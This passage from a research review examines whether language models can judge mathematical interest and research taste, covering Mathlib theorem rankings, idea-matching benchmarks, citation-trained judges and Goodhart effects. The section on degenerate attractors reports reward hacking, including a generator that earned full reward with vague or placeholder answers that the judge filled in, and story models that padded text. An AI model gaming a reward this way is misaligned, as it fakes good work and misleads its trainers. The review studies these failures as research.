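On the model-written problems, however, the models' ratings no longer followed people's. The highest correlation between any model's ratings and people's was 0.336, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.109). That corresponds to an R² of 0.11, compared with at least 0.48 for every model on the human-written problems. Models that agreed more with people on the human-written problems tended to agree less on the model-written ones, though this could easily be chance (r = −0.450, p = 0.165).

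This is the most worrying result in the study for open-ended search, but it is far from conclusive. With 24 problems, the 95% interval for the best judge's correlation runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.65. Even the upper end gives an R² of only 0.42, so the small number of problems probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The problems may also have been harder to rank, because each was an attempt at an interesting contest problem and none was as trivial as 28 + 13. Averages over 15 people are also noisy. Mishra and colleagues report no split-half figure for this panel, so people may not have agreed much with each other either.

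They suggest this is because models and people write different kinds of problems. When they plotted embeddings of the problems, the human-written and model-written ones mostly fell in separate regions. If they are right, a model's success at judging human-written material is weak evidence that it will judge an open-ended system's output well.

Two small comparisons of how language models and experts judge mathematical conjectures are somewhat more encouraging. In *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026), one mathematician and a language model used the same criteria to rate the quality of 15 conjectures written by o3-mini. Their scores correlated at 0.60 (interval 0.13 to 0.85). *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) reports moderate agreement between model referees and an expert review of part of the material (κ = 0.47, where 0 is chance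 and 1 is perfect agreement). It also warns that model judges may favour conjectures that sound ambitious. Both comparisons concern overall quality, which includes more than interest.

### What mathematicians single out

Gangloff looked at choices that mathematicians had already made instead of asking for ratings. Most of the data come from Mathlib, the main library of theorems for Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof. Gangloff used 237,115 of its theorems and recorded three ways people single out some of them. Contributors often list a file's main results at the top (3,205 theorems). Curators keep lists of notable theorems, including one of 100 famous results and one for an undergraduate curriculum (414 theorems). The community also names some theorems, such as Fermat's little theorem (1,684 theorems).

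Using these choices to measure interest assumes that a group is more likely to single out theorems it finds more interesting. Gangloff discusses several cases where this fails. A famous author's theorem gets more attention than an equally good one by an obscure author, and a curriculum may include a result because it is easy to teach. But these distortions affect different groups, and the three sets of theorems barely overlap, so a pattern that appears in all three probably has more to do with the theorems than with the distortions.

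Gangloff then gave each theorem a score:

score = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + … + w₁₅ × feature₁₅

Each feature is a percentile that compares the theorem with others in its subfield. The features include the length of the proof relative to the statement, the length of the longest chain of earlier results leading to the theorem, how many subfields the proof draws on, and how much the theorem differs from earlier ones. A few features use language models, for example to measure how surprising the wording is. The weights w set how much each feature counts. Gangloff fitted them separately to each group's choices and tested them on files not used in the fitting.

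The measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a theorem the group singled out gets a higher score than one it passed over. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC of 0.78 means the score orders 78% of such pairs correctly.

The alternative to this formula was a language-model judge, Qwen2.5-32B. It was given a theorem's statement without its name and rated how significant working mathematicians would consider the theorem, from 0 for a routine lemma to 9 for a landmark.

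| What ranks the theorems | Main results of a file | Curated lists | Named results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Use by later theorems | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

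No single feature did as well as the combination, which is evidence against one well-chosen formula capturing interest. Adding a measure of how much later theorems use a result did not improve the score based on the 15 features. An exploring system could therefore rank a theorem as soon as the theorem was proved. When deciding what to try to prove, it would have to do without the features that depend on the proof, and the AUROC for main results then falls to 0.674.

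The features had an unfair advantage in this table, because some of them use the proof and the judge was given only the statement. Gangloff therefore gave the judge the proofs of about 24,000 theorems as well and repeated the comparison on those theorems.

| What ranks the theorems | Main results of a file | Curated lists | Named results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 features | 0.748 | 0.775 | 0.812 |
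| Judge, statement and proof | 0.761 | 0.820 | 0.794 |
| Features and judge together | 0.790 | 0.834 | 0.835 |

The judge is now clearly ahead on the curated lists, while the other two differences are within the margin of error. Combining the judge with the features works best throughout, so each provides information that the other lacks.

Unlike the judge, the formula has weights that anyone can read, but it is no less dependent on people, since Gangloff fitted the weights to mathematicians' choices. (FERMAT, a system that Tsoukalas and colleagues built in 2025, instead searches for a measure of interest that leads the system itself to discover more concepts.)

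### The judge and the canon

The judge's lead was about the same on every curated list, 0.046 to 0.061, and it trailed the features slightly on named results. These results count against the explanation that the judge leads on the curated lists because it has memorized famous statements. If that were the reason, its lead should be largest on the lists of landmark theorems and vanish on the undergraduate curriculum. It should also do well on named results, which are famous almost by definition.

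Gangloff concludes that the judge has learned the canon, the results that mathematicians teach, survey and list as landmarks. This is knowledge about the community, which nobody could infer from a theorem or its proof. It could not help a learner that produces something entirely new, because the canon does not yet include a theorem that nobody has stated.

The judge can still rate new work to some extent. Gangloff collected 1,418 papers posted between November 2025 and August 2026, after the judge's release, and tested whether it could tell which results the authors had stated in the introduction. Its AUROC was 0.702, slightly higher than on papers from 2010 to 2018, so its performance did not come from training on the new papers. The features reached only 0.590. Gangloff attributes their weakness to missing information, since an ordinary paper, unlike a Lean file, doesn't list every earlier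 result a proof uses. The wording may also have helped the judge, because authors write introductions for readers new to the paper, and a result stated there may be more self-contained than a later lemma.

### How much do mathematicians agree?

To measure how much the three groups have in common, Gangloff fitted one set of common weights for all of them, plus a small deviation for each. The common weights capture what Gangloff calls shared interestingness, the part of people's judgments of interest that different evaluators have in common. For each group, the question is how much accuracy is lost by using the common weights alone:

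share = (AUROC with common weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with the group's own weights − 0.5)

For the main results of a file, this ratio is (0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5), or 91%. It is 99% for the curated lists and 98% for named results. A theorem tends to score higher if its proof is long compared with its statement, rests on a deep chain of earlier results and draws on several subfields.

The method partly guarantees these shares, because each group's choices helped to determine the common weights. Gangloff also ran a stricter test, fitting the weights to one group and using them on another. Weights fitted to named results, for instance, gave an AUROC of 0.706 on main results, compared with 0.783 for weights fitted to main results themselves. By the same formula, that is a share of 73%, and the six possible pairings range from 73% to 95%. The groups still have most of their preferences in common,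 but less than the headline figures suggest.

The shares also cover only what the 15 features can express. Two mathematicians who both prefer deep proofs might disagree about whether number theory is worth studying, and this method would count them as agreeing.

Subfields did not have their own tastes, at least in these terms. When Gangloff gave algebra, probability and the other subfields separate weights, the predictions got slightly worse. Individual mathematicians do have their own tastes. Gangloff split the papers of each of 500 prolific authors in half and used each half to estimate the author's personal deviation in taste. The two estimates correlated at 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for random sets of papers from the author's field. Knowing an author's taste raised the AUROC on that author's other papers by only 0.008.

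### Other libraries and later choices

All three groups work on Mathlib, so their agreement could be specific to that library. Gangloff therefore applied Mathlib's common weights, reduced to five features, to two older libraries with different communities and logics. In Metamath, these weights ranked a list of 100 famous theorems almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath itself (0.769 against 0.778). In HOL Light, they did better than weights fitted to HOL Light on theorems named after a person (0.749 against 0.715) but worse on the list of famous theorems (0.686 against 0.739), of which only 27 were available for the test.

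The weights failed on theorems with other kinds of names, where the AUROC was 0.416, worse than guessing. Many of these theorems in Metamath are elementary, such as the commutative law. People name such laws because they use them constantly, but a formula that rewards long, deep proofs ranks them near the bottom. Even where the weights did transfer, everyone involved was a mathematician with similar training, so the agreement may not reflect anything objective.

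Gangloff also tested whether the scores could predict curators' later choices. Using Mathlib's history, Gangloff fitted weights to the curated lists as they stood at four past dates and ranked the theorems that were not yet on them. In predicting which theorems curators later added, the weighted scores had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.85, and the judge had one of 0.85 to 0.89. But most of the additions were classics that had only recently entered Mathlib, so this test again largely measures agreement with the established canon.

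Citations are a better test of new work, but the results on this test were weaker. Gangloff looked at 4,244 papers from which later authors had cited some theorems by number but not others. The features and the judge together predicted which theorems were cited with an AUROC of 0.601. A simpler predictor reached 0.625. It used whether the authors had put the result in their introduction and whether they had called it a theorem, a proposition or a lemma.

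### Telling a theorem from its near-copies

One of Gangloff's tests closely resembles the problem that OMNI's filter is meant to solve. A language model wrote dull variants of 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out. The variants were special cases, weaker versions, routine generalisations or trivial changes. An automated prover confirmed that each variant was true, so it could be told apart from the original only by how interesting it was.

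The judge ranked the original first in 34% of cases, compared with 21% for a random choice. With the trivial changes removed, it did so in 45% of cases, compared with 26% for a random choice. The features seemed to do better, at 62%, but nearly all of this came from how predictable each statement was given the preceding text in its file, which mathematicians write to lead up to the theorem they kept. Without this predictability measure, the features picked the original in 33% of cases, compared with 21% by chance, and even that small advantage did not carry over to kinds of variant not used in the fitting.

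The judge and the features are therefore fairly good at telling a major theorem from an ordinary lemma, but poor at telling a major theorem from a near-copy. OMNI's language model had an easier task, since its prompt listed what the agent could already do and gave examples of boring repeats. Gangloff's judge rated each statement in isolation, where a near-copy of an important theorem may well deserve almost the same rating as the original. Gangloff suggests comparing the variants with one another, which might help a good deal.

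Definitions were even harder. The judge could barely pick out the ones that Mathlib's contributors mark as the main definitions of a file (AUROC 0.549). The features did a little better (0.609), and later use did best (0.677). A definition seems to matter because of the theorems it makes possible, which don't exist yet when somebody proposes it. Gangloff advises that an exploring system keep a new definition provisionally and see whether it proves useful.

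### Answering questions and asking them

Neither study used today's best models. The newest models Mishra and colleagues tested date from 2025, and both of Gangloff's judges date from 2024. Newer models are far better at mathematics and might also be better judges. But their successes in 2026 are weak evidence about their taste, because they mostly answered questions that people had posed.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. In August, Quanta Magazine wrote that AI's greatest successes in mathematics had come from Erdős's problems. In October, OpenAI announced a much larger set of results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372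 of them. The model solved 63% of these in full and special cases of another 27%.

Tests of mathematical ability have the same limit. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. At least one system produced an acceptable proof for seven of them. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, but had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure whether AI can find them.

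## Can language models tell which research is worth doing?

One way to test whether a model can find good questions is to give it everything researchers had published by a certain date, ask what it would work on next, and compare its answers with what the researchers did. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on four areas of AI research. The models have more freedom here than in the game worlds of the earlier experiments. Crafter came with a list of tasks and Craftax with a score to improve, but a researcher starts with neither, and it can take years to find out whether a topic was a good choice.

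### Proposals from a frozen library

For each area, Zhong and colleagues built a library of papers published up to the end of 2025 and a separate collection of papers the same research community published from January to August 2026. Each library holds between 30,000 and 95,000 papers, and each 2026 collection between 1,136 and 5,188. The largest collection covers machine learning systems, the study of how to train and run models efficiently. The others cover code generation, world models (models that predict how an environment responds to actions) and automated research.

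Six language models wrote the proposals. An agent had 20 steps to search the library, read, plan and redraft before submitting one proposal, which could cite only papers the agent had found there. Zhong and colleagues collected more than 90,000 proposals and compared them with the 2026 papers in two ways.

Citation matching concerns what an agent reads. The overlap between two documents is

overlap = number of papers that both cite / number of papers that at least one cites

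Two documents that cite 20 papers each and have 6 in common score 6/34, or 18%. With 2 in common, they score 2/38, or 5%. The benchmark finds the closest human paper for every proposal and the closest proposal for every human paper. It then averages each set of scores and combines the two averages so that the result is high only if both are. Otherwise, a model could score well by writing hundreds of proposals about one popular area of the field.

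Idea matching concerns what the agent proposes. A language model condenses each abstract into five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. For every human paper, another model looks at the five most similar proposals and decides, part by part, whether any of them agrees with the paper. Rare agreements count for more:

weight of a part = −log₂(share of human papers that another human paper matches on that part)

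Among 2026 papers on machine learning systems, 28% share their problem with another 2026 paper, but only 4% share their approach. The weights are therefore about 1.8 for the problem and 4.6 for the approach. When three people repeated 40 of the model's comparisons, their majority verdict agreed with the model's 70% to 88% of the time, depending on the part.

Human papers seldom match one another either, so a raw score means little by itself. Zhong and colleagues therefore scored the 2026 papers against each other to set a human level, which is 16% to 21% for citations and 11% to 14% for ideas.

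### Same problems, different plans

On average, the models reached about 26% of the human level on citation matching and 18% on idea matching. No model reached half the human level in any area. Most tests used 300 proposals. When Zhong and colleagues enlarged some tests to include as many proposals as human papers, up to 17 times more, matching rose a little and then levelled off.

More context didn't help much either. Some agents got a statistical overview of their field, covering its most common tasks and methods and how crowded each was. These agents had the lowest citation matching of the four set-ups in 19 of 24 comparisons. Assigning each agent a topic, with or without letting it read other agents' proposals, made the proposals far more varied but hardly any closer to the human papers.

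When DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose its own topics in automated research, its proposals lacked variety. It covered 36 kinds of research task, while people covered 200, and more than a quarter of the methods it proposed amounted to building a benchmark, compared with 7% for people. With assigned topics and access to other proposals, it covered 192 kinds of task and missed few of the community's tasks or methods. But it combined them differently, covering only about half of the community's pairings of task and method.

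The table shows how often a proposal agreed with a human paper on each part of an idea, for two models with assigned topics in machine learning systems.

| Part of the idea | Matched by another human paper | Matched by Llama 4 Scout | Matched by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 28.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| Motivation | 42.6% | 20.3% | 3.0% |
| Approach | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Research plan | 7.2% | 0.9% | 0.04% |

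In this area, both models fall further behind people on the approach and the plan than on the problem. *TastyBench*, a research update from December 2025, distinguishes strategic taste (choosing a problem) from tactical taste (choosing how to attack it). Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is tactical. The pattern isn't universal. Across all four areas, Llama 4 Scout stayed at roughly a third of the human level on every part.

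One of their examples concerns a model too large for a computer's fast memory, so the computer has to keep fetching parts of it, called experts, from slow storage. The human researchers retrained the component that picks the experts so that it would reuse recent ones. Qwen3.8-27B's proposal was to leave the model unchanged and use the user's prompt to predict which experts to fetch in advance. The benchmark counts this as a mismatch on approach, but the comparison doesn't show that fetching in advance is the worse idea.

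Part of the gap probably comes from differences in information rather than taste. Researchers who published in 2026 could read each other's new work during the year, and many were presumably continuing projects from their own labs. The agents' library ended in December 2025. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this difference and treat the human level as a reference line. A fairer comparison would ask researchers to write proposals from the same frozen library. The six models are also not among the strongest of 2026, although the newer ones matched fewer human ideas than the older ones (14% of the human level, compared with 26%).

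### Training a judge on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, are more optimistic. They define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, and measure impact by citations. From 2.1 million papers, they made 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. They use reinforcement learning to train a language model to read the two titles and abstracts, write out its reasoning and predict which paper has more citations. The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

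Each test pair appears in both orders, and the judge scores a point only if it is right both times. A judge that guessed at random would score 25%. The table gives the results for the larger of the two main judges, which has 30 billion parameters.

| What the judge had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
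| Citations in mathematics, after training on computer science only | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Citations in physics, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Citations in other fields, after training on computer science only | 63.9% | 71.2% |
| Peer reviewers' scores at a machine learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention online | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The judge did as well on papers from the year after its training data as on older ones. It also transferred to fields missing from its training, but the model was already good at judging those fields before this training, which added only 3.4 points in mathematics. Much of what Tong and colleagues call learned taste must have come from the model's original training on text. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the papers up to 2024 without special training.

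They then used a smaller version of the judge to train an idea generator. The generator reads the title and abstract of a recent paper and writes several ideas for a follow-up. The judge compares every idea with every other, and the reward is the share of comparisons an idea wins:

reward = number of rival ideas beaten / number of rival ideas

An idea that beats five of seven rivals therefore gets 5/7, or about 0.71.

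The trained generator's ideas beat the untrained generator's in 81.5% of comparisons, and in 83.0% when the starting papers came from after the training period. However, three language models decided these comparisons by majority vote, and nobody carried out the ideas. A generator trained against a judge that had never learned from citations won 73.0% and 70.5% of the same comparisons. Most of the improvement therefore came from training against a model's ratings, whether or not that model had learned from citations. The usual risk of such training is that the generator learns to produce ideas that the judge rates highly but that are no better.

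*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can spot methods that won't work, using 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. According to *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), the models were strongly biased towards approval. An idea that sounds important but would fail could therefore win many of the comparisons in the generator's test.

The judge's accuracy of over 80% is compatible with the poor results in *IdeaTaste* because the tasks are so different. Tong's judge compares pairs of finished papers that people had already thought worth writing and whose citation counts differ greatly, and it never has to propose a direction. Models do much worse when the ideas are untested and the choice is closer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare research proposals and kept 92 pairs on which the researchers'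 preferences were strong. They estimate that such researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a comment on *TASTE*, one reader objected that both the researchers and the model had too little information or time to judge well, since people spent only about ten minutes per proposal and the model used little computation and had no web search.

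### Why citations are a poor measure of worth

A citation is some evidence of a paper's worth, since another researcher found the paper useful enough to mention. But the number of citations also depends on how many people could cite it. A modest improvement to a method that thousands of researchers use can easily collect more citations than a deep result in a field of fifty people.

Well-known scientists also tend to get more credit for similar work, which makes them better known still. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of peer review, adjusts its citation counts for the reach of the authors' earlier work so that fame is not mistaken for quality. It also warns that visibility, networks and resources can influence these counts.

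Presentation also seems to affect how often a paper is cited. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) compares the most-cited tenth of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with the least-cited tenth. The most-cited papers were easier to read on 12 of 15 measures, though the differences were small. Gangloff's results on theorem citations suggested the same.

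Academics tend to define research quality by rigour, originality and significance rather than citations, according to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025). *TastyBench* measures taste by how quickly a paper gathers citations, but says this measure may be flawed.

Tong and colleagues addressed some of these problems. One test paired papers linked to the same faculty member, and another paired papers on closely related topics. Training still improved the judge by 8 to 12 points, so it had learned more than which names and subjects are fashionable. Its success at predicting peer reviewers' scores is perhaps the best evidence that it picks up some quality, because reviewers score a paper before most of its citations arrive. The judge could still have learned what readers find appealing in an abstract, and it cannot check whether a method works because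 it sees only titles and abstracts.

Popularity is a particularly poor guide for a system meant to explore indefinitely. When nobody works on a research direction, nobody cites it, so a judge trained on citations has few examples of such directions succeeding. Tong and colleagues note that important papers can go almost uncited at first, and they suggest modelling how citations develop over time.

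### Whose taste?

Citations also average over everyone in a field, while individual researchers disagree. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to learn individual taste. They generated five ideas for each of 400 requests that people had sent to an online research tool. Two PhD researchers rated all 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2 by how much they liked them. Three language models rated the same ideas on qualities such as novelty and feasibility. Gu and colleagues then trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores and checked how often it correctly predicted which of two ideas a rater had preferred.

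| Reward model trained on the ratings of | Correct for researcher A | Correct for researcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Researcher B | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Each researcher's own reward model predicted that researcher best, so there are individual differences to learn. But the advantage was small, at 2 points for one researcher and 5 for the other. Even these figures may be slightly too high, because Gu and colleagues chose the best version of each model using the same requests on which they compared the models.

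The differences between people and language models were much larger. A reward model trained on Haiku's ratings did slightly worse than guessing at predicting researcher B's preferences, while Haiku's and Gemini's reward models were almost interchangeable, each predicting the other's preferences about 91% of the time. Some of this gap reflects how the raters worked, since the researchers gave a single overall score and the models filled in a detailed form. Two researchers are also too few to show how much researchers differ in general, but the smaller difference between these two fits Gangloff's finding that mathematicians' individual tastes added little to what they had in common.

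Gu and colleagues also trained an idea generator for each of the two researchers who served as raters. One researcher preferred their own generator's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an older model, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did so in 17 of 30. Either result could easily be due to chance.

### Is likeness to people the right standard?

All these measures define success as agreement with people. If an agent proposed an excellent direction that no researcher happened to pursue in 2026, *IdeaTaste* would score it the same as a useless one. A benchmark built this way cannot detect machine taste that is better than human taste, and it would penalise the discoveries people might most want an open-ended system to make. Zhong and colleagues partly concede this, calling their matching scores a description of what a community chose, not a standard of merit.

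They replied with a review in which eleven experienced reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which was which. Half of each group had a counterpart in the other group. The proposals without a counterpart got the lowest average on every quality that the reviewers rated, though they should have done well if the models were finding good directions that people had overlooked. The table gives some of the scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

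| Documents | Contribution | Feasibility | Expected success | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers with a counterpart | 53.5 | 74.5 | 69.0 | 50.0 |
| Human papers without one | 54.5 | 76.3 | 72.4 | 49.0 |
| Proposals with a counterpart | 45.5 | 66.2 | 54.2 | 39.2 |
| Proposals without one | 45.1 | 61.5 | 46.6 | 37.9 |

This is weaker support than it sounds. The two groups of proposals differ by about one point overall and by less than half a point on contribution. The only sizeable gap is in expected success, and with 48 proposals in each group, some of that gap could be due to chance. The reviewers thought the unmatched proposals were less likely to succeed, but almost as worthwhile if they did.

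The comparison with human papers has two problems. Reviewers read abstracts, and the abstract of a finished paper usually reports that the method worked, which makes it easy to expect success. Reviewers also labelled 86% of the machine-written proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the human papers, so the blinding did little to prevent any bias against machine-written work.

The ratings of individual models are a bigger problem for using likeness to human ideas as a standard. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got by far the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few and got the highest, 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. Each figure is based on only 16 proposals, but a measure of taste should not rank the worst-rated model first. Perhaps vague proposals are easier to match.

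The more serious problem with the reply is that the reviewers belong to the communities whose choices the benchmark records. They are likely to have the most confidence in approaches they have seen succeed, so all eleven could judge a valuable but unfamiliar direction infeasible.

The same difficulty affects a study by Du and Chung (2026), *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* They gave groups of agents the research questions of three published papers, withheld the findings, and let them investigate freely. The agents rediscovered 63% of the findings. One author of an original paper then rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond it, and gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5 for dwelling on minor details. These ratings may well be fair, since the agents tended to drift towards questions that were easy to investigate, but they come from one person judging alternatives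 to their own work.

Running the proposed experiments makes the assessment less dependent on opinion. Kanke had six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, read seven new papers on language processing, propose small experiments, predict the outcomes and rank the experiments by how much they were worth pursuing. Separate agents then attempted all 415, even those ranked last. Three language models judged the results and found 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. The proposers' first choices matched the judges' favourites more often than random picks would, but Kanke could not show that these choices were better than the experiment each model had written down first. A model may write its favourite first, so its preferences could still be useful. Many proposals were also predictable, as 44% appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that models had written from the papers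 alone.

An experiment can show that a prediction was right, but not that the answer was worth having. Kanke still relied on judges trained on human writing to decide that. Du and Chung came closest to finding a good direction that people had missed. They asked their agents to investigate subliminal learning, in which a language model trained only on number sequences written by another model picks up that model's preference for cats. The agents found that the effect fails under certain training settings, which a human team reported at about the same time. They also found that training only the model's early layers restores the effect, which the human team had not reported. A benchmark that scored only similarity to the human paper would have given no credit for this second finding. But Du and Chung picked it out by hand, after searching the agents' reports for findings they considered interesting.

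## Does the judge create degenerate attractors of its own?

A judge can rate ordinary tasks fairly well and still be a bad training target. In OMNI's main tests, a language model sorted a list that researchers had already written, so the tasks could not change in response to the model's mistakes. Tong and colleagues, however, trained an idea generator on a judge's verdicts. If the judge overrates a certain kind of idea, this training makes the generator produce more of that kind. Citing Goodhart's law, Zhang and colleagues predicted the same problem for their own method, OMNI, if a task generator were fine-tuned to score well with its model of interestingness, which might eventually make the model a poor indicator of what is interesting.

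### How much of a winning score is error?

Suppose a judge's score for a task is

score = true interest + error

where true interest and error are independent and follow the same bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score of 4 could come from a very interesting task or from a very generous error. Because the two quantities vary in exactly the same way, neither is the likelier source, and a task with a score of 4 has on average 2 points of each. Half of any winner's excess score is error.

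Such a judge is still useful, because judging more tasks continues to turn up more interesting ones. The best-scoring of 1,000 tasks gets about 4.6 points, so its true interest is about 2.3. The best-scoring of a million gets about 6.9, so its true interest is about 3.4.

It helps because very large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, they are uncommon but still frequent enough to matter. The table compares the two cases. The error has a standard deviation of 1 in both, but in the last column it follows a heavy-tailed distribution (a rescaled Student's t with three degrees of freedom).

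| Tasks to choose from | Winner's true interest, bell-curve errors | Winner's true interest, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 | about 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | about 0.06 |

When the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, the highest-scoring of a million tasks typically scores around 70, nearly all of it error. It is the task the judge is most wrong about, and its true interest is close to average. Searching a thousand times as many tasks made the result worse.

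*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that the expected true value of whatever scores above a threshold grows without bound as the threshold rises, provided that the error is independent of true value and has a light enough tail, and that true value has no upper limit. To find out whether this harmless case applies, the paper suggests checking the tail of the judge's scores, because if it is light, the tail of the errors probably is too. Random samples rarely reach the extreme end of the distribution, so the researchers also searched for strings of text that got the highest possible reward.

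When the judge is used as a filter, its worst errors matter only if the pool happens to contain outputs that trigger them. But a generator trained on the judge's scores searches for high-scoring outputs, and once it finds a kind that the judge overrates, it can produce it again and again.

OMNI's filter is at the safe end of this range. It had only about 1,100 tasks to sort, and a trivial task that slipped through did little harm. Evolutionary search is riskier, even if nobody trains a generator. In Earle and colleagues' Picbreeder archives, unreadable grey patterns built up even though Gemini only chose which images to breed from.

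### What generators learn to exploit

Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, trained a language model to propose new ideas in response to research questions taken from published papers. A second model, the judge, compared each idea with the abstract of the original paper and gave a reward of 1 if the method was essentially the same and 0 if it wasn't.

The generator found several ways to get the reward without producing the idea. Some of its answers were very long, and others were vague enough to match almost anything. A few contained only a placeholder, such as "... the answer part ...". The judge, which was given the question and the abstract, filled in the missing idea while reasoning about the answer. It then compared its own idea with the abstract, found a good match and gave the generator the maximum score.

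Similar tricks have appeared in story writing. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a language model to write stories, using a model of people's preferences as the reward, and added penalties for faults as they appeared. By step 10 of training, there was a penalty for dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself or goes in circles. The method added a penalty for garbled text at step 15 and one for padding at step 25, when stories ran well past 2,000 words with extra scenes and epilogues.

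A judge can also reduce variety even when each output looks fine on its own. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) rewarded a story generator whenever a language model preferred its story to one written by a person. They used a different, stronger model for the final evaluation to check that the generator hadn't merely learned the first judge's quirks. The generator's stories won more often, but they covered a narrower range of features such as genre, tone and pacing, and were less like human stories.

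These judges rated quality or similarity to a known answer, not novelty or interest, so the evidence from them supports Zhang and colleagues' prediction only indirectly. Salimi and colleagues chose similarity because they consider language models better at detecting it than at recognising novelty. If they are right, a judge of interest would probably be easier to fool.

The closest test of novelty as a training target used a reward for diversity and no judge. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, trained a small language model, Qwen-7B, to produce more varied text. It succeeded by one of their measures, because separate runs became less alike. But when they read the transcripts, they found that each run had degenerated into repeating its own nonsense, which counted as diversity because it differed from run to run. This is a degenerate attractor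 in the original sense, much like the television.

### Repairing the judge

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues proposed but did not test a remedy they call open-endedness with human feedback. People rate the model's judgments of what is interesting, and researchers fine-tune the model on those ratings as often as necessary.

The heavy-tailed example shows why retraining the judge matters. Suppose people look only at the 100 highest-scoring tasks out of a million and pick the one they find most interesting. Its true interest would be about 2.7, far above 0.06. But the best of 100 randomly chosen tasks would reach about 2.5, so the judge would have contributed almost nothing. Fine-tuning the judge could do better, because correcting one bad judgment may also fix the same kind of error on thousands of other tasks.

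The evidence on repairs is encouraging but limited. Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty prompts for their judge before settling on a system in which two models analyse each idea and a third decides. They tested it on 177 examples labelled by seven experts. The share of rewarded ideas that deserved their reward rose from 85% with the original judge to 100% with the final system, and experts rated the resulting generator's ideas above those of rival systems. However, the examples came from earlier training runs, so they mostly cover tricks that the researchers already knew about. Even a perfect score on 177 cases is compatible with an error rate of nearly 2%, which a generator that searches for errors could exploit.

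Damani and colleagues built the correction into the training. Alongside the generator, they trained a network called a discriminator to tell its stories from human ones, and the reward became

reward = judge's verdict (1 or 0) × probability that a person wrote the story

If the generator overuses some device, the discriminator learns to recognise it and the device no longer raises the reward. With this reward, the generator's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, and its stories were more varied than those from training on the judge alone. But the method pulls the generator back towards what people have already written. That is reasonable for short stories, but it would hinder a system meant to move beyond existing work.

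### Narrowing without any training

A language model can also get stuck without being trained to maximize a score. In their main experiment, Kong and colleagues had three copies of a model converse for 1,000 rounds. They prompted each copy that it was in an infinite space without rules and could do whatever it wanted. Each copy had a memory of recent messages and could retrieve older ones. They ran the experiment three times with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

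They turned every ten rounds of text into an embedding and measured how far the conversation had moved from its start:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity to the first ten rounds

The models kept using new words, but the meaning of their text changed little. Over the last 500 rounds, the average distance from the start was only 0.192 and was no longer clearly rising. Text from Microsoft's Phi-4 fell into two clusters in all three of its runs, one about clarifying tasks and giving structured responses, and the other about feedback, learning and implementation.

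For comparison, Kong and colleagues measured how far each comment in 2,000 Reddit discussion threads was from the first comment in its thread. They did the same for messages from four models.

| Message | Distance from the first message, Reddit | Distance from the first message, models |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.690 | 0.283 |
| 92nd | 0.748 | 0.458 |

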